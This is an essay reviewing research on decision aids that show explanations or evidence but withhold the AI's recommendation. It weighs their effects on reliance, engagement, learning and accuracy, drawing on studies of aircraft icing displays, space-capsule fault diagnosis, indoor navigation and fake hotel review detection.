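# Decision aids that explain without recommending: effects on engagement, learning and accuracy

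## Information without a recommendation: the idea and its terms

A decision aid is a computer system that helps a person make a choice, such as whether to grant a loan, which diagnosis to record, or where to land an aircraft with a sick passenger. Most aids that use artificial intelligence give a recommendation, an explicit statement of which answer or action to choose, and many also explain it. A smaller number leave the recommendation out. They show the user reasons, facts, similar cases or arguments, and the user has to work out the answer from these. Designers of such aids hope that people who must finish the reasoning themselves will keep thinking, learn something and catch more of the model's mistakes. However, users will probably also get some decisions wrong that a recommendation would have helped them get right, because a model that is usually right is less useful to someone who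 cannot see its conclusion.

A bank officer, for example, might review a loan application from a 34-year-old who has an income of 50,000 and would repay over five years. In one version of the screen, a line at the top shows the AI's recommendation to grant the credit, and marks beside each fact show how heavily it weighed in the model's calculation. Another version keeps the marks but removes the recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger (2021) drew these two screens side by side in *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*. On both, the officer can also call up similar past applications or ask what change in the applicant's details would reverse the model's decision. A third version, not in their drawing, would list the facts for and against granting the loan in two columns, without indicating which column weighed more in the model's calculation.

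The screen with the marks and no recommendation is an explanation-only aid, which shows the reasons behind a model's answer but hides the answer. The screen with the two columns is an evidence-only aid, which shows evidence bearing on each possible answer and recommends none. The two look alike, but only an explanation-only aid requires a model to have produced an answer. A search engine that fetches documents on both sides of a question is an evidence-only aid even if no model has ever answered the question.

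### Why hide the answer?

Explanations were originally supposed to help people check recommendations and reject bad ones. Experimental support for this is mixed at best. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) cites several experiments in which explanations changed decisions very little, and some in which people followed wrong recommendations more often when an explanation came with them.

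In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw only a language model's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when the recommendation was to reject. Both kinds of help led to better screening than no help. But evaluators who saw rationales followed the recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, and their decisions were no better.

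*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), a longer account of the same experiment, gives more detail on where the extra deference arose. The proposals were entries to a 2024 health equity challenge held by MIT Solve, a platform for social enterprises, and the recommendations came from OpenAI's GPT-4. On objective criteria, such as whether an entry met a factual requirement, adding a rationale made no difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and the 72 experts were no more resistant than the 156 community screeners. This is worrying because evaluators have the least to check a fluent rationale against when the criterion is a matter of judgement.

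The bare recommendation did well in this experiment and the trouble came from adding prose to it, so the results are not a case for hiding the answer. No evaluator saw a rationale without a recommendation, so we cannot tell whether the same prose would have done less harm, or any good, by itself. Lane and colleagues also point out that a language model's rationale is a plausible story that fits the output and may not reflect how the model produced it. Highlighted words or feature weights computed from the model are a different sort of explanation, and may persuade differently.

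### Reliance, engagement and cognitive forcing

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means departing from it when it is right. An invented example shows why judging a design requires both. The loan model is right on 80 of 100 applications. The same officer works through them twice, with no memory of the first round, once seeing the recommendation and once seeing only the explanation.

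| What the officer sees | Agrees with the model where it is right (80 cases) | Agrees with the model where it is wrong (20 cases) | Officer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 76 | 12 | 76 + 8 = 84 |
| Explanation only | 64 | 6 | 64 + 14 = 78 |

Hiding the answer cuts over-reliance from 60% (12 of 20) to 30% (6 of 20) but raises under-reliance from 5% (4 of 80) to 20% (16 of 80). Overall, the officer makes six more wrong decisions.

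When there are two possible answers and the model is right with probability *p*, an officer with an under-reliance rate of *u* and an over-reliance rate of *o* is right with probability *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). Hiding the model's answer therefore improves accuracy only when (1 − *p*) times the fall in over-reliance exceeds *p* times the rise in under-reliance. If the model is right 80% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than four points for every point that under-reliance rises. At 95%, it has to fall by more than nineteen. An experiment that reports only lower over-reliance therefore leaves out the rate that affects accuracy more, and the effect of that rate grows as the model improves.

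These terms raise two problems. First, an officer who cannot see the model's answer cannot knowingly follow it. If the officer would have got the same six applications wrong with no aid, the explanation did not mislead them, and calling those errors "over-reliance" is hard to justify. Only a comparison group without any aid can show whether that is the case. Second, both terms presuppose a right answer, as Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin observe in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. For analysts' judgement calls where two choices were equally defensible, they flipped a coin to decide which one an AI agent would favour, then counted how often the analysts made the same choice. The analysts did so 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. This measures deference without any claim about who was right.

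Cognitive engagement is the effort a person puts into working through information, as opposed to accepting or skipping it. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use stand-ins such as time on the task, clicks, or incidental learning, which is knowledge gained as a by-product of doing the task. The nutrition experiments, on which much of the argument for explanation-only aids rests, measured incidental learning. Each stand-in is open to doubt. For example, Lane and colleagues tracked mouse activity and found that evaluators who clicked more when the AI advised failing a proposal on objective grounds overrode that advice more often. Looking more closely may have made them doubt the advice, but it is equally plausible that evaluators who already had doubts clicked more to find support for them.

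Cognitive forcing designs are interfaces that make people think before receiving a recommendation, or instead of receiving one. In the usual version, users give their own answer before seeing the model's. Miller summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Overall task performance did not differ significantly, and participants liked the forcing designs least. An explanation-only aid extends this idea by never showing the model's answer.

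### The stages of a decision

People who design cockpits and control rooms faced a version of this choice long before there were AI explanations to show or hide. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that Schemmer and colleagues build on. It divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over wholly or in part:

1. Acquiring information. For the loan, a program fetches the applicant's credit file and bank records.
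2. Analysing it. A program works out the ratio of debt to income, or predicts the chance of default.
3. Selecting a decision. A program picks "grant" or "refuse".
4. Acting. A program sends the letter and pays out the money.

This scheme rates automation on a ten-level scale, on which the person is responsible for the decision at the lower five levels and the machine has control at the upper five. Each stage can have its own level, so a system need not have a single level of automation. A bank, for example, might automate the first two stages completely and leave the other two to its staff.

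That arrangement is information-only automation, in which the machine gathers or analyses information and the operator chooses the action. A status display shows the situation and belongs to the first two stages, while a command display shows what to do and belongs to the third. Early experiments on status displays in aviation and process control compared the two, and they are the reason people expect it to matter whether an aid only informs or also recommends an action.

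Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, sort present-day AI aids in the same way. They place an aid that recommends high on their scale, because the system does its own analysis and makes its own selection while the person only supervises. They place an aid that offers evidence on competing hypotheses in the middle, because it automates part of the analysis but not the selection. In their view, asking users for their own answer first does not move a recommending aid down the scale, because the machine still runs its analysis separately and the person must still make sense of the output afterwards, now anchored by their first answer.

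A second classification, from research on business software, draws finer distinctions where explanation-only aids are hard to place. As Schemmer and colleagues describe it, Mark Silver distinguished three forms of guidance that a decision support system can give. Suggestive guidance recommends an action ("grant the loan") or offers a short set of recommended alternatives. Informative guidance gives relevant facts without suggesting or implying what to do ("the applicant has missed two payments since 2021"). Quasi-suggestive guidance falls between the two. It makes no explicit recommendation but lets the user infer one directly. "Nine of the ten most similar applicants got their loans" would be an example.

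### Hiding the answer and keeping the explanation

In 2021, Schemmer and colleagues named this class of system Intelligent Decision Assistance. They define it as an AI that supports humans and explains its reasoning but does not recommend an explicit decision or action. The underlying model can solve the whole problem, but the interface does not show the solution.

They give three reasons. In the short term, they worry about automation bias, the habit of using a machine's cue as a substitute for looking and thinking. In the medium term, they worry that engagement drops, and in the long term, that people lose skills or never acquire them. Their example is a firm of brokers that installs an AI to pick investments. The brokers stop working through the decisions and their skill decays. When the regulations change, the firm has to retrain the AI, but its brokers no longer have the knowledge this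 requires, while competitors who never installed the AI still do. Deskilling therefore harms the AI as well as the staff, because experts label its training data and are supposed to notice when it goes wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues derive three hypotheses from this: that Intelligent Decision Assistance increases engagement with the task, that people who use it outperform people working alone, and that it reduces the disadvantages of automation, above all deskilling. The second hypothesis sets a low bar because it compares the aid with no aid. A bank that already owns the model would want to know how the aid compares with simply showing the recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues grant that their design will most likely perform worse than full automation where the model is far better than the person.

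They then looked for evidence in published experiments. A database search in early 2021 found 256 articles, of which five, with 12 experiments in total, had tested people who saw explanations but no recommendation. Three of the five reported that people performed better with the explanations than alone. The other two found no effect, though they did find signs of automation bias when the model's prediction was visible. None of the five had measured engagement, so there was no evidence for or against the hypothesis that motivates the design, and there was only indirect evidence on deskilling. Older work on guidance was somewhat more encouraging. They cite a study by Parkes in which suggestive guidance led to automation bias and informative guidance did not, and one by Montazemi and colleagues in which suggestive guidance was better for simpler tasks and informative guidance for more complex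 ones.

Those older results may not carry over, because an explanation of a hidden answer often isn't informative guidance. One of the explanations that Schemmer and colleagues propose for the loan officer is a counterfactual, a statement of the smallest change that would alter the model's decision. In their example, an applicant earns £30,000, and the explanation states that the decision would change at £45,000. Since a higher income wouldn't turn an approval into a refusal, the officer can infer that the model's answer is "refuse", and the aid has become quasi-suggestive. Similar past cases shown with their outcomes also let the officer infer the answer whenever most of the outcomes agree.

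The opposite failure is an explanation that can't be interpreted without the recommendation. A screen might show that the decision would change if the loan ran for seven years instead of five. The officer can't tell from this whether the aid favors approving or rejecting the loan, because a longer term lowers the monthly payments but also leaves more time for things to go wrong.

A toy model shows how hard it can be to avoid both failures. Suppose the model adds up points and grants a loan when the total is above zero. Income contributes +5, payment history −3 and the length of the loan −1. The total is +1, so the model would grant the loan.

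- If the screen shows all three numbers, the officer can add them up, and the recommendation is there in all but name.
- If it shows only the sizes (5, 3 and 1), the officer learns that income outweighs everything else but not whether this income counts for the applicant or against.
- If it shows only the directions, there is one fact in favour and two against, and a quick count points to refusal, the reverse of what the model concluded.

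Experimenters have had to make this choice. Some of the studies that Schemmer and colleagues reviewed used a single colour to highlight the words that influenced a model's answer, and some used different colours for words that pushed towards one answer or the other. When the two-colour version brings people closer to the model's accuracy, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they thought better about the text or read the model's answer off the colours.

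### Evaluative AI

Miller objects to hiding the answer for a different reason. An explanation-only aid still explains only the machine's decision and gives no information about other options the user may be considering. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right decision and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, offers evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. Miller compares current explained recommendations to Bluster's advice, and sees cognitive forcing as the same advice given after a pause.

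Miller proposes evaluative AI, a decision aid that, like Prudence, gives the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses. The tool greys out the unlikely ones, leaving three, and the clinician chooses which to examine. If the clinician picks basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The clinician can then open melanoma and see the evidence for and against that diagnosis.

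This design differs from the 2021 proposal in two ways. The user chooses which options to examine, and the aid gives evidence for and against every option, however the model rates it. Miller defends the design on the grounds that skilled people arrive at a few candidates by intuition and then test them against the evidence. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on a first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, which an explanation of a recommendation rarely provides.

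Later work gives some support to two-sidedness in particular. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures what share of the AI answers that users judged correct were actually wrong. Among the explanation types compared, this share was lowest for one that gave both the merits and the demerits of the answer. Participants could see the AI's answer throughout, so the result supports adding the case against a recommendation but doesn't show whether to remove the recommendation.

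Evaluative AI can also hint at a recommendation. Cutting seven diagnoses to three is already a partial selection, and a clinician could infer a favourite by counting the items in each list. Miller partly recognises this and suggests that a tool might withhold the probabilities behind its shortlist, since people could fixate on the most likely option just as they fixate on a recommendation. A larger worry, which Miller acknowledges, is that people who skip explanations may skip evidence too, and evidence on several options is more to read than one answer. Miller replies that people will pay attention to information they asked for, in an order that suits how they think. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence that people would accept the extra reading, given that participants in the forcing experiments disliked the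 designs that made them work. The tests of evaluative AI have to settle whether people will use the evidence. Miller recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore.

### How far the cockpit analogy goes

Not all of these aids work like status displays, so the older results on those displays may not carry over fully. A gauge in a control room shows that the pressure in a tank is falling, and the operator decides whether to close a valve. The gauge shows everything the instrument has measured about the tank. It doesn't recommend an action because the instrument never computes one.

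In many AI tasks there is no such gap between situation and action. When a model sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake, "this one is fake" both describes the situation and is the answer the user has to give. Hiding that label withholds the model's finding and shows only how the model reached it. For the loan officer, the closest equivalent to a gauge would be a forecast, such as "one in nine applicants like this one defaults", but Schemmer and colleagues expressly exclude systems that produce forecasts from their proposal. Evidence-only aids are closer to the older design, especially those that fetch documents or records, because fetching and sorting are the first two stages.

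Schemmer and colleagues do not apply the analogy to their own design. They place the design at the decision stage, which they say distinguishes it from data analytics, which they assign to the information stages. Elsewhere they write that it mainly supports what Herbert Simon called the intelligence phase of a decision, the searching and sorting of the problem that comes before any choice. The two statements are compatible if the first describes what the machine computes and the second describes what the person receives. But the person knows that the machine has a recommendation it isn't showing, whereas an operator watching a pressure gauge has no hidden recommendation to ask for. Schemmer and colleagues expect the withholding to annoy people, particularly under time pressure, and suggest a possible compromise in which the explanation appears by default and the recommendation on request.

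## Status displays and command displays in aviation and process control

Much of the belief that status displays do less damage than command displays when they are wrong comes from four experiments published between 1990 and 2012. In each, people made decisions using an aid that was right most of the time but not always, and researchers measured how its errors affected those decisions.

### Identifying aircraft

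In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury asked 32 people to identify aircraft. One group had no aid, a second saw status information about the aircraft, a third saw a recommendation, and a fourth saw both. When the aid was right, all three aided groups outperformed the unaided group by about the same amount. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least in the status-only group.

If people do better with status information alone than with a recommendation alone, the reason could be that the information helps or that the recommendation harms. The fourth group saw both, so comparing it with the status group isolates the effect of adding a recommendation.

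Leaving out the recommendation did not measurably worsen performance when the aid was right, and it improved performance when the aid was wrong. But with about eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance when the aid was right.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, and the two stalls call for nearly opposite responses. In a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. In a tailplane stall the pilot pulls back on the controls and raises the flaps. Pilots can't always tell which one they have, because the tail is often out of sight. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said that looking for ice was their main way of detecting it. The project's engineers were designing a system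 to work out the ice's effect from how the aircraft was flying, and they needed to decide what it should show the crew.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested status and command displays on 27 commercial pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that gave the location of the ice, and nine had a command display that gave the response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The simulator also reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that real icing causes, so the pilots had some evidence of their own. The aid was right 70% of the time.

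Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots using either one did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with the command display. Wrong information also hurt performance more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) identifies the main problem as pilots following the aid even though what they could feel contradicted it.

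Bragg and colleagues report how often the pilots stalled, with results pooled across the two displays. The rate was 30% with no aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. At these rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of encounters (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid, though the rates would probably change, since people tend to rely more on an aid that is right more often. The status display was the safer of the two, but the pooled figures don't show whether it was safer than having no aid.

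Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be preferable in high-risk work such as space flight, medicine and process control. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, made a more qualified suggestion to use a command display for emergencies that need an immediate response, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display where there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. Their example of an emergency is a stall. However, in a stall close to the ground, which is the case the experiment tested, the need for a fast response favours a command display, while the danger of a wrong response favours a status display.

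Descriptions of what the command group saw also differ. Bragg and colleagues describe a display of the appropriate response, whereas Manzey and colleagues describe one that gave both the icing condition and the response. If the first description is right, pilots with the command display had no diagnosis to compare with the shaking they felt, and the missing diagnosis could explain their larger losses just as well as the command could.

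### A military task at two levels of reliability

The icing aid had only one overall level of reliability, but Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested two levels in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decisions in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit on a simulated battlefield. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information. Three others automated progressively more of the decision, and the most automated one named a single best choice. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

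Compared with working unaided, people were faster when the aid was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues note that the loss of accuracy was greatest when the aid named one best choice. But the advantage of information-only automation depended on reliability. When the aid was 80% reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy more under all three forms of decision automation than under information automation. When it was 60% reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy under both decision and information automation.

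This makes some sense if people have to trust a recommendation before it can mislead them. They have good reason to be wary of recommendations from an aid that fails two times in five, but wrong information still gives them worse material to reason from. The 80% condition is closer to the aids organisations would install, so the result is moderately encouraging for information-only designs. It also rules out the simpler idea that people can easily correct an aid's mistakes as long as they make the final choice.

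### Taking the aid away

Manzey and colleagues also tested people after removing the aid, which the other three studies did not do. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Automatic controls kept oxygen, cabin pressure, temperature and other quantities within range until a fault occurred, such as a jammed valve or a broken sensor. An alarm came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. During the one-minute repair, the student also had to control the affected part of the system by hand. Tank levels, flow meters and history graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the software recorded what each student checked.

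One group of 14 students had no aid. The other three groups, also of 14, each had an aid that named the fault. The first did only this. The second also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out. The third listed the actions and carried them out once the student approved. In the four-stage model, the three aids extended to analysis, selection and action respectively.

The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. All of them worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids diagnosed all 18 regular faults correctly and then got an extra one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

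| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, and actions carried out on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range during faults | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

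When the aids were right, the three aided groups diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group in the same blocks. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The first two columns show the effect of adding recommended actions to a diagnosis, and they are almost the same in every row. The recommendations didn't speed up the students' work, make them noticeably more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, or worsen their later manual work. Manzey and colleagues had expected more automation to make accepting the wrong diagnosis more common, but they found no significant difference between the groups. With 14 students in each group, the study could detect only a large difference.

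One possible reason the icing experiment found a difference and this one didn't is that all three groups here saw the same wrong diagnosis. Finding the fault was a large part of the students' job, and even the least automated aid did it for them. For that part of the job, the diagnosis was the answer, like the label "fake" on a hotel review. The experiment had no aid that gathered the relevant readings without naming the fault, which would have been the nearest equivalent to information-only automation.

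The click records also show that, of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped any of the readings needed to check it. The other 11 had opened every one, even though the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as they had when the aid was right.

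The researchers followed up with a second experiment in which 88 students all used the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. The results suggest that people may accept a wrong diagnosis because they don't check everything they need to, because they notice a contradiction but discount it, or because they open the right readings without taking them in. The third error is a problem for any study that uses clicks to measure cognitive engagement, because the students who made it clicked on everything they should have.

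Letting people see an aid fail before they depend on it may prevent some of the errors that designers hope to prevent by hiding the recommendation. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on a similar task, in which between 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never experienced a failure of the aid, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

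In the final block, the students worked without the aid. After two hours with an aid that named every fault for them, they diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster. The only sign of a lost skill was in the group whose aid had controlled the oxygen for them, who were worse at controlling it by hand. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and they combined the first two aided groups and compared them with the third to get a significant result. Two hours is also far too short to test the slow loss of expertise that Schemmer and colleagues fear.

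An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on essentially the same task, suggests the opposite. One aid recommended actions, and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People who had used the more automated aid coped better when the automation failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two aids also put people under different time pressure and that practice effects were strong. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that more automation always means less checking.

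### Pooling the results

These results are uneven and come from small groups, so they are hard to interpret individually. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that several of them wrote, covering 18 experiments. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by amount of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments whose conditions fell on both sides of the line between analysing information and selecting an action.

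Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second of those figures is weaker support for withholding recommendations than it seems. Both experiments came from Manzey's group, and in the one described above, performance declined only with the aid that carried out actions, not with the one that recommended them. The experiments on wrong advice are better evidence against recommendations. Wrong advice is a different kind of failure from a breakdown, because a pilot who gets a wrong instruction has to notice the error, whereas an operator whose aid has shut down knows that it is gone.

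It is also uncertain whether the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues reply that although the amount of automation had no effect in that study, the study was not a proper test of the trade-off.

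### Learning the way around a building

All these experiments measured how well people made decisions or controlled a system, which is not quite the same as measuring what they learned. They recorded speed, accuracy, how much a wrong aid hurt performance and, in some cases, how people performed after the aid was removed. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues compared decisions made with and without an aid, but did not test what people had learned from using one. Manzey and colleagues did remove the aid, but their students had already spent a 4.5-hour session learning the system and had passed a test on its faults, so the last block shows how well they kept and improved a skill they already had. A direct test of learning needs people who start out knowing little and who later answer questions or do the task without the aid.

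Dey, Karahalios and Fu (2018), in *Getting There and Beyond*, ran a test of this kind with indoor navigation. An arrow that shows when to turn works like a command display, and a marker that shows where you are works like a status display. They recruited 32 people who had never been in a particular university building and gave each a tablet with one of four interfaces, with eight people per interface. Two interfaces showed a floor plan with either turn arrows or a position marker. The other two showed a live camera view with either turn arrows or a dial whose hand pointed towards the destination.

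Everyone walked four set routes with the tablet. After each route they drew the directions of three landmarks from the starting point and sketched the path they had taken. At the end they put the tablet away and tried to find three places from photographs.

| Average per person | Floor plan, arrows | Floor plan, position marker | Camera view, arrows | Camera view, dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first route | 4 min 15 s | 5 min 30 s | 4 min 20 s | 5 min 44 s |
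| Total time for all four routes | 18 min 44 s | 19 min 12 s | 19 min 4 s | 19 min 0 s |
| Error in landmark directions | 39° | 32° | 47° | 30° |
| Errors in the sketched path | 6.9 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Places found without help, out of three | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

People without arrows took over a minute longer on the first route. Times on the later routes did not differ significantly, and total times over all four were nearly equal. People without arrows also learned more about the building. They made about half as many errors when sketching their paths, judged the directions of landmarks better and found more places on their own. When each view was analyzed separately, the improvement in path sketches was significant with both the floor plan and the camera view, but the other two improvements were significant only with the camera view.

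Removing the arrows didn't improve everything. At the end of the guided walks, participants also drew a plan of the whole floor, and those with position information did not draw significantly better plans than those with arrows. Nor were they significantly better at recognising photographs of places they had passed. Seeing a floor plan on the tablet helped people draw the plan, and seeing a camera view helped them recognise the photographs, so what they learned depended partly on what the tablet had shown them. This matters for any aid that is supposed to teach as a by-product, because people may learn the features on the screen and little else.

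Dey and colleagues argue that people learned more because they had to relate their position to their surroundings and choose their own turns. That is plausible, but the marker and the dial also gave people continuous information about where they were or where the destination lay, which the arrows did not. The design can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of the effort. A fifth group with both arrows and position information, like the fourth group in Crocoll and Coury's experiment, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If that group had learned as much as the people without arrows, the arrows would have done no harm, and designers could keep them and add the position marker.

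The tablet in this experiment also located people to within about 1.5 metres, and the researchers never gave anyone a wrong arrow or a false position. The experiment provides the clearest evidence on learning, but none of these studies tested both learning and responses to wrong advice. In this group of studies, the evidence that leaving out the recommendation helps people learn comes from 32 people in one building, tested in the same session.

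## Detecting fake hotel reviews from highlighted words

Lai and Tan (2019) ran an early test of showing people a machine-learning model's reasons but not its answer. They first posted the paper, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, in 2018.

Lai and Tan asked participants to read hotel reviews and decide whether each was genuine or deceptive. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor. An earlier research team had collected the other half by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write about imaginary stays. The reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Lai and Tan trained a classifier on 80% of them, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

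### From word weights to highlights

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which ignores word order and gives each word a fixed weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a review, much as the toy loan model added up points, and the sign of the total determines the label.

For each review, Lai and Tan took the ten words with the largest weights, ignoring the signs. One version of the screen highlighted all ten in the same colour, and another, the heatmap, used darker shades of blue for words with larger weights. Lai and Tan left out the signs, which would have revealed the predicted label, so both screens are strictly explanation-only aids.

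Another version showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive, each with its true label. Because there was always one of each, the pair did not reveal the classifier's answer, which makes this version closer to an evidence-only aid.

Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each after practising on three with the answers revealed.

| What people saw with the review | Correct judgements |
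|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Two example reviews | Not significantly better than nothing |
| Highlighted words | Slightly but significantly better than nothing |
| Heatmap | Slightly but significantly better than nothing |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and example reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

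The heatmap did best of the three aids without a label, but not significantly better than the other two. People shown example reviews took the longest, an average of 14.4 minutes, compared with 8.3 minutes for those who saw the label and its accuracy. They had more to read, and the extra time did not lead to a significant improvement.

### What the label added

Showing the predicted label raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over no aid, a relative gain of 21%. Comparing the heatmap with and without the label best measures the effect of hiding the label. People who saw both were right 72.5% of the time. People who saw only the heatmap were right significantly less often than people who saw only the label, who were right 61.9% of the time, so hiding the label lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

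Most of the gain came from people deferring to the classifier. People shown the label and heatmap agreed with the label 78.7% of the time. They were right 72.5% of the time and the classifier 87%, so they must have barely distinguished its correct labels from its wrong ones, following about 79% of the former and 74% of the latter. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words instead, people still agreed with 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than with no highlighting. People also did better than with the label alone when they were falsely told that the classifier was 50% accurate, but this advantage disappeared when they were also told that 50% meant "5 out of 10 times".

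Following this classifier was a good policy, even with over-reliance at 74%. By the earlier formula, hiding the label would have to cut over-reliance by almost seven points for every point it added to under-reliance to keep accuracy from falling. People would have been more accurate if they had followthe classifier every time. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar shortfall in a more recent deception-detection experiment, where participants scored 0.76 with help from a model that scored 0.90 by itself (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

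### Why the highlights helped so little

Without aid, people detected fake reviews at almost exactly chance accuracy, so they had little knowledge to help them interpret the highlights. A loan officer who sees "missed payments" highlighted knows that it counts against the applicant, but it is less clear what a highlighted "Chicago" means in a hotel review. In these data the word was a sign of deception, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. A reader could just as easily guess that naming the city is a sign of having been there. Highlighting also adds no new information to the review, whereas a fact-checking aid retrieves documents that do.

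Lai and Tan suspect that the small gain from highlights came from the three practice reviews. One of these, a deceptive review, had "my" highlighted many times, and one participant said they "tried to match the pattern from the example". Without the practice, the highlights might not have helped at all. The result is therefore strong evidence against giving novices unexplained highlights, but much weaker evidence about experts who already know what the cues mean.

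### Tutorials and coloured highlights

If people did badly because they didn't know the cues, teaching them the cues should help. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested this on the same reviews in three experiments with 480 people each. Some tutorials listed guidelines from research papers, for example that genuine reviews say more about the layout of the room and deceptive ones use more superlatives. Other tutorials had people judge ten reviews, showing them the true answer, the classifier's answer and the highlighted words after each one.

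In the first experiment, people then judged 20 new reviews with no aid and got about 60% right, whichever tutorial they had taken. Only the guidelines and a random selection of examples gave significantly better results than no tutorial. The combination of guidelines and chosen examples did not, although 90% of the people who took it called it useful. The tutorials taught people deliberately and gave them the answers, so this experiment can't show whether people pick up the cues from highlights alone. The nutrition experiments tested this more directly.

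In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and most people also had an aid while judging. Single-colour highlights still didn't improve accuracy significantly compared with having no aid. But when Lai and colleagues coloured the words green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive", accuracy rose to about 70%. Adding the predicted label brought no further significant gain, and neither did then adding guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy.

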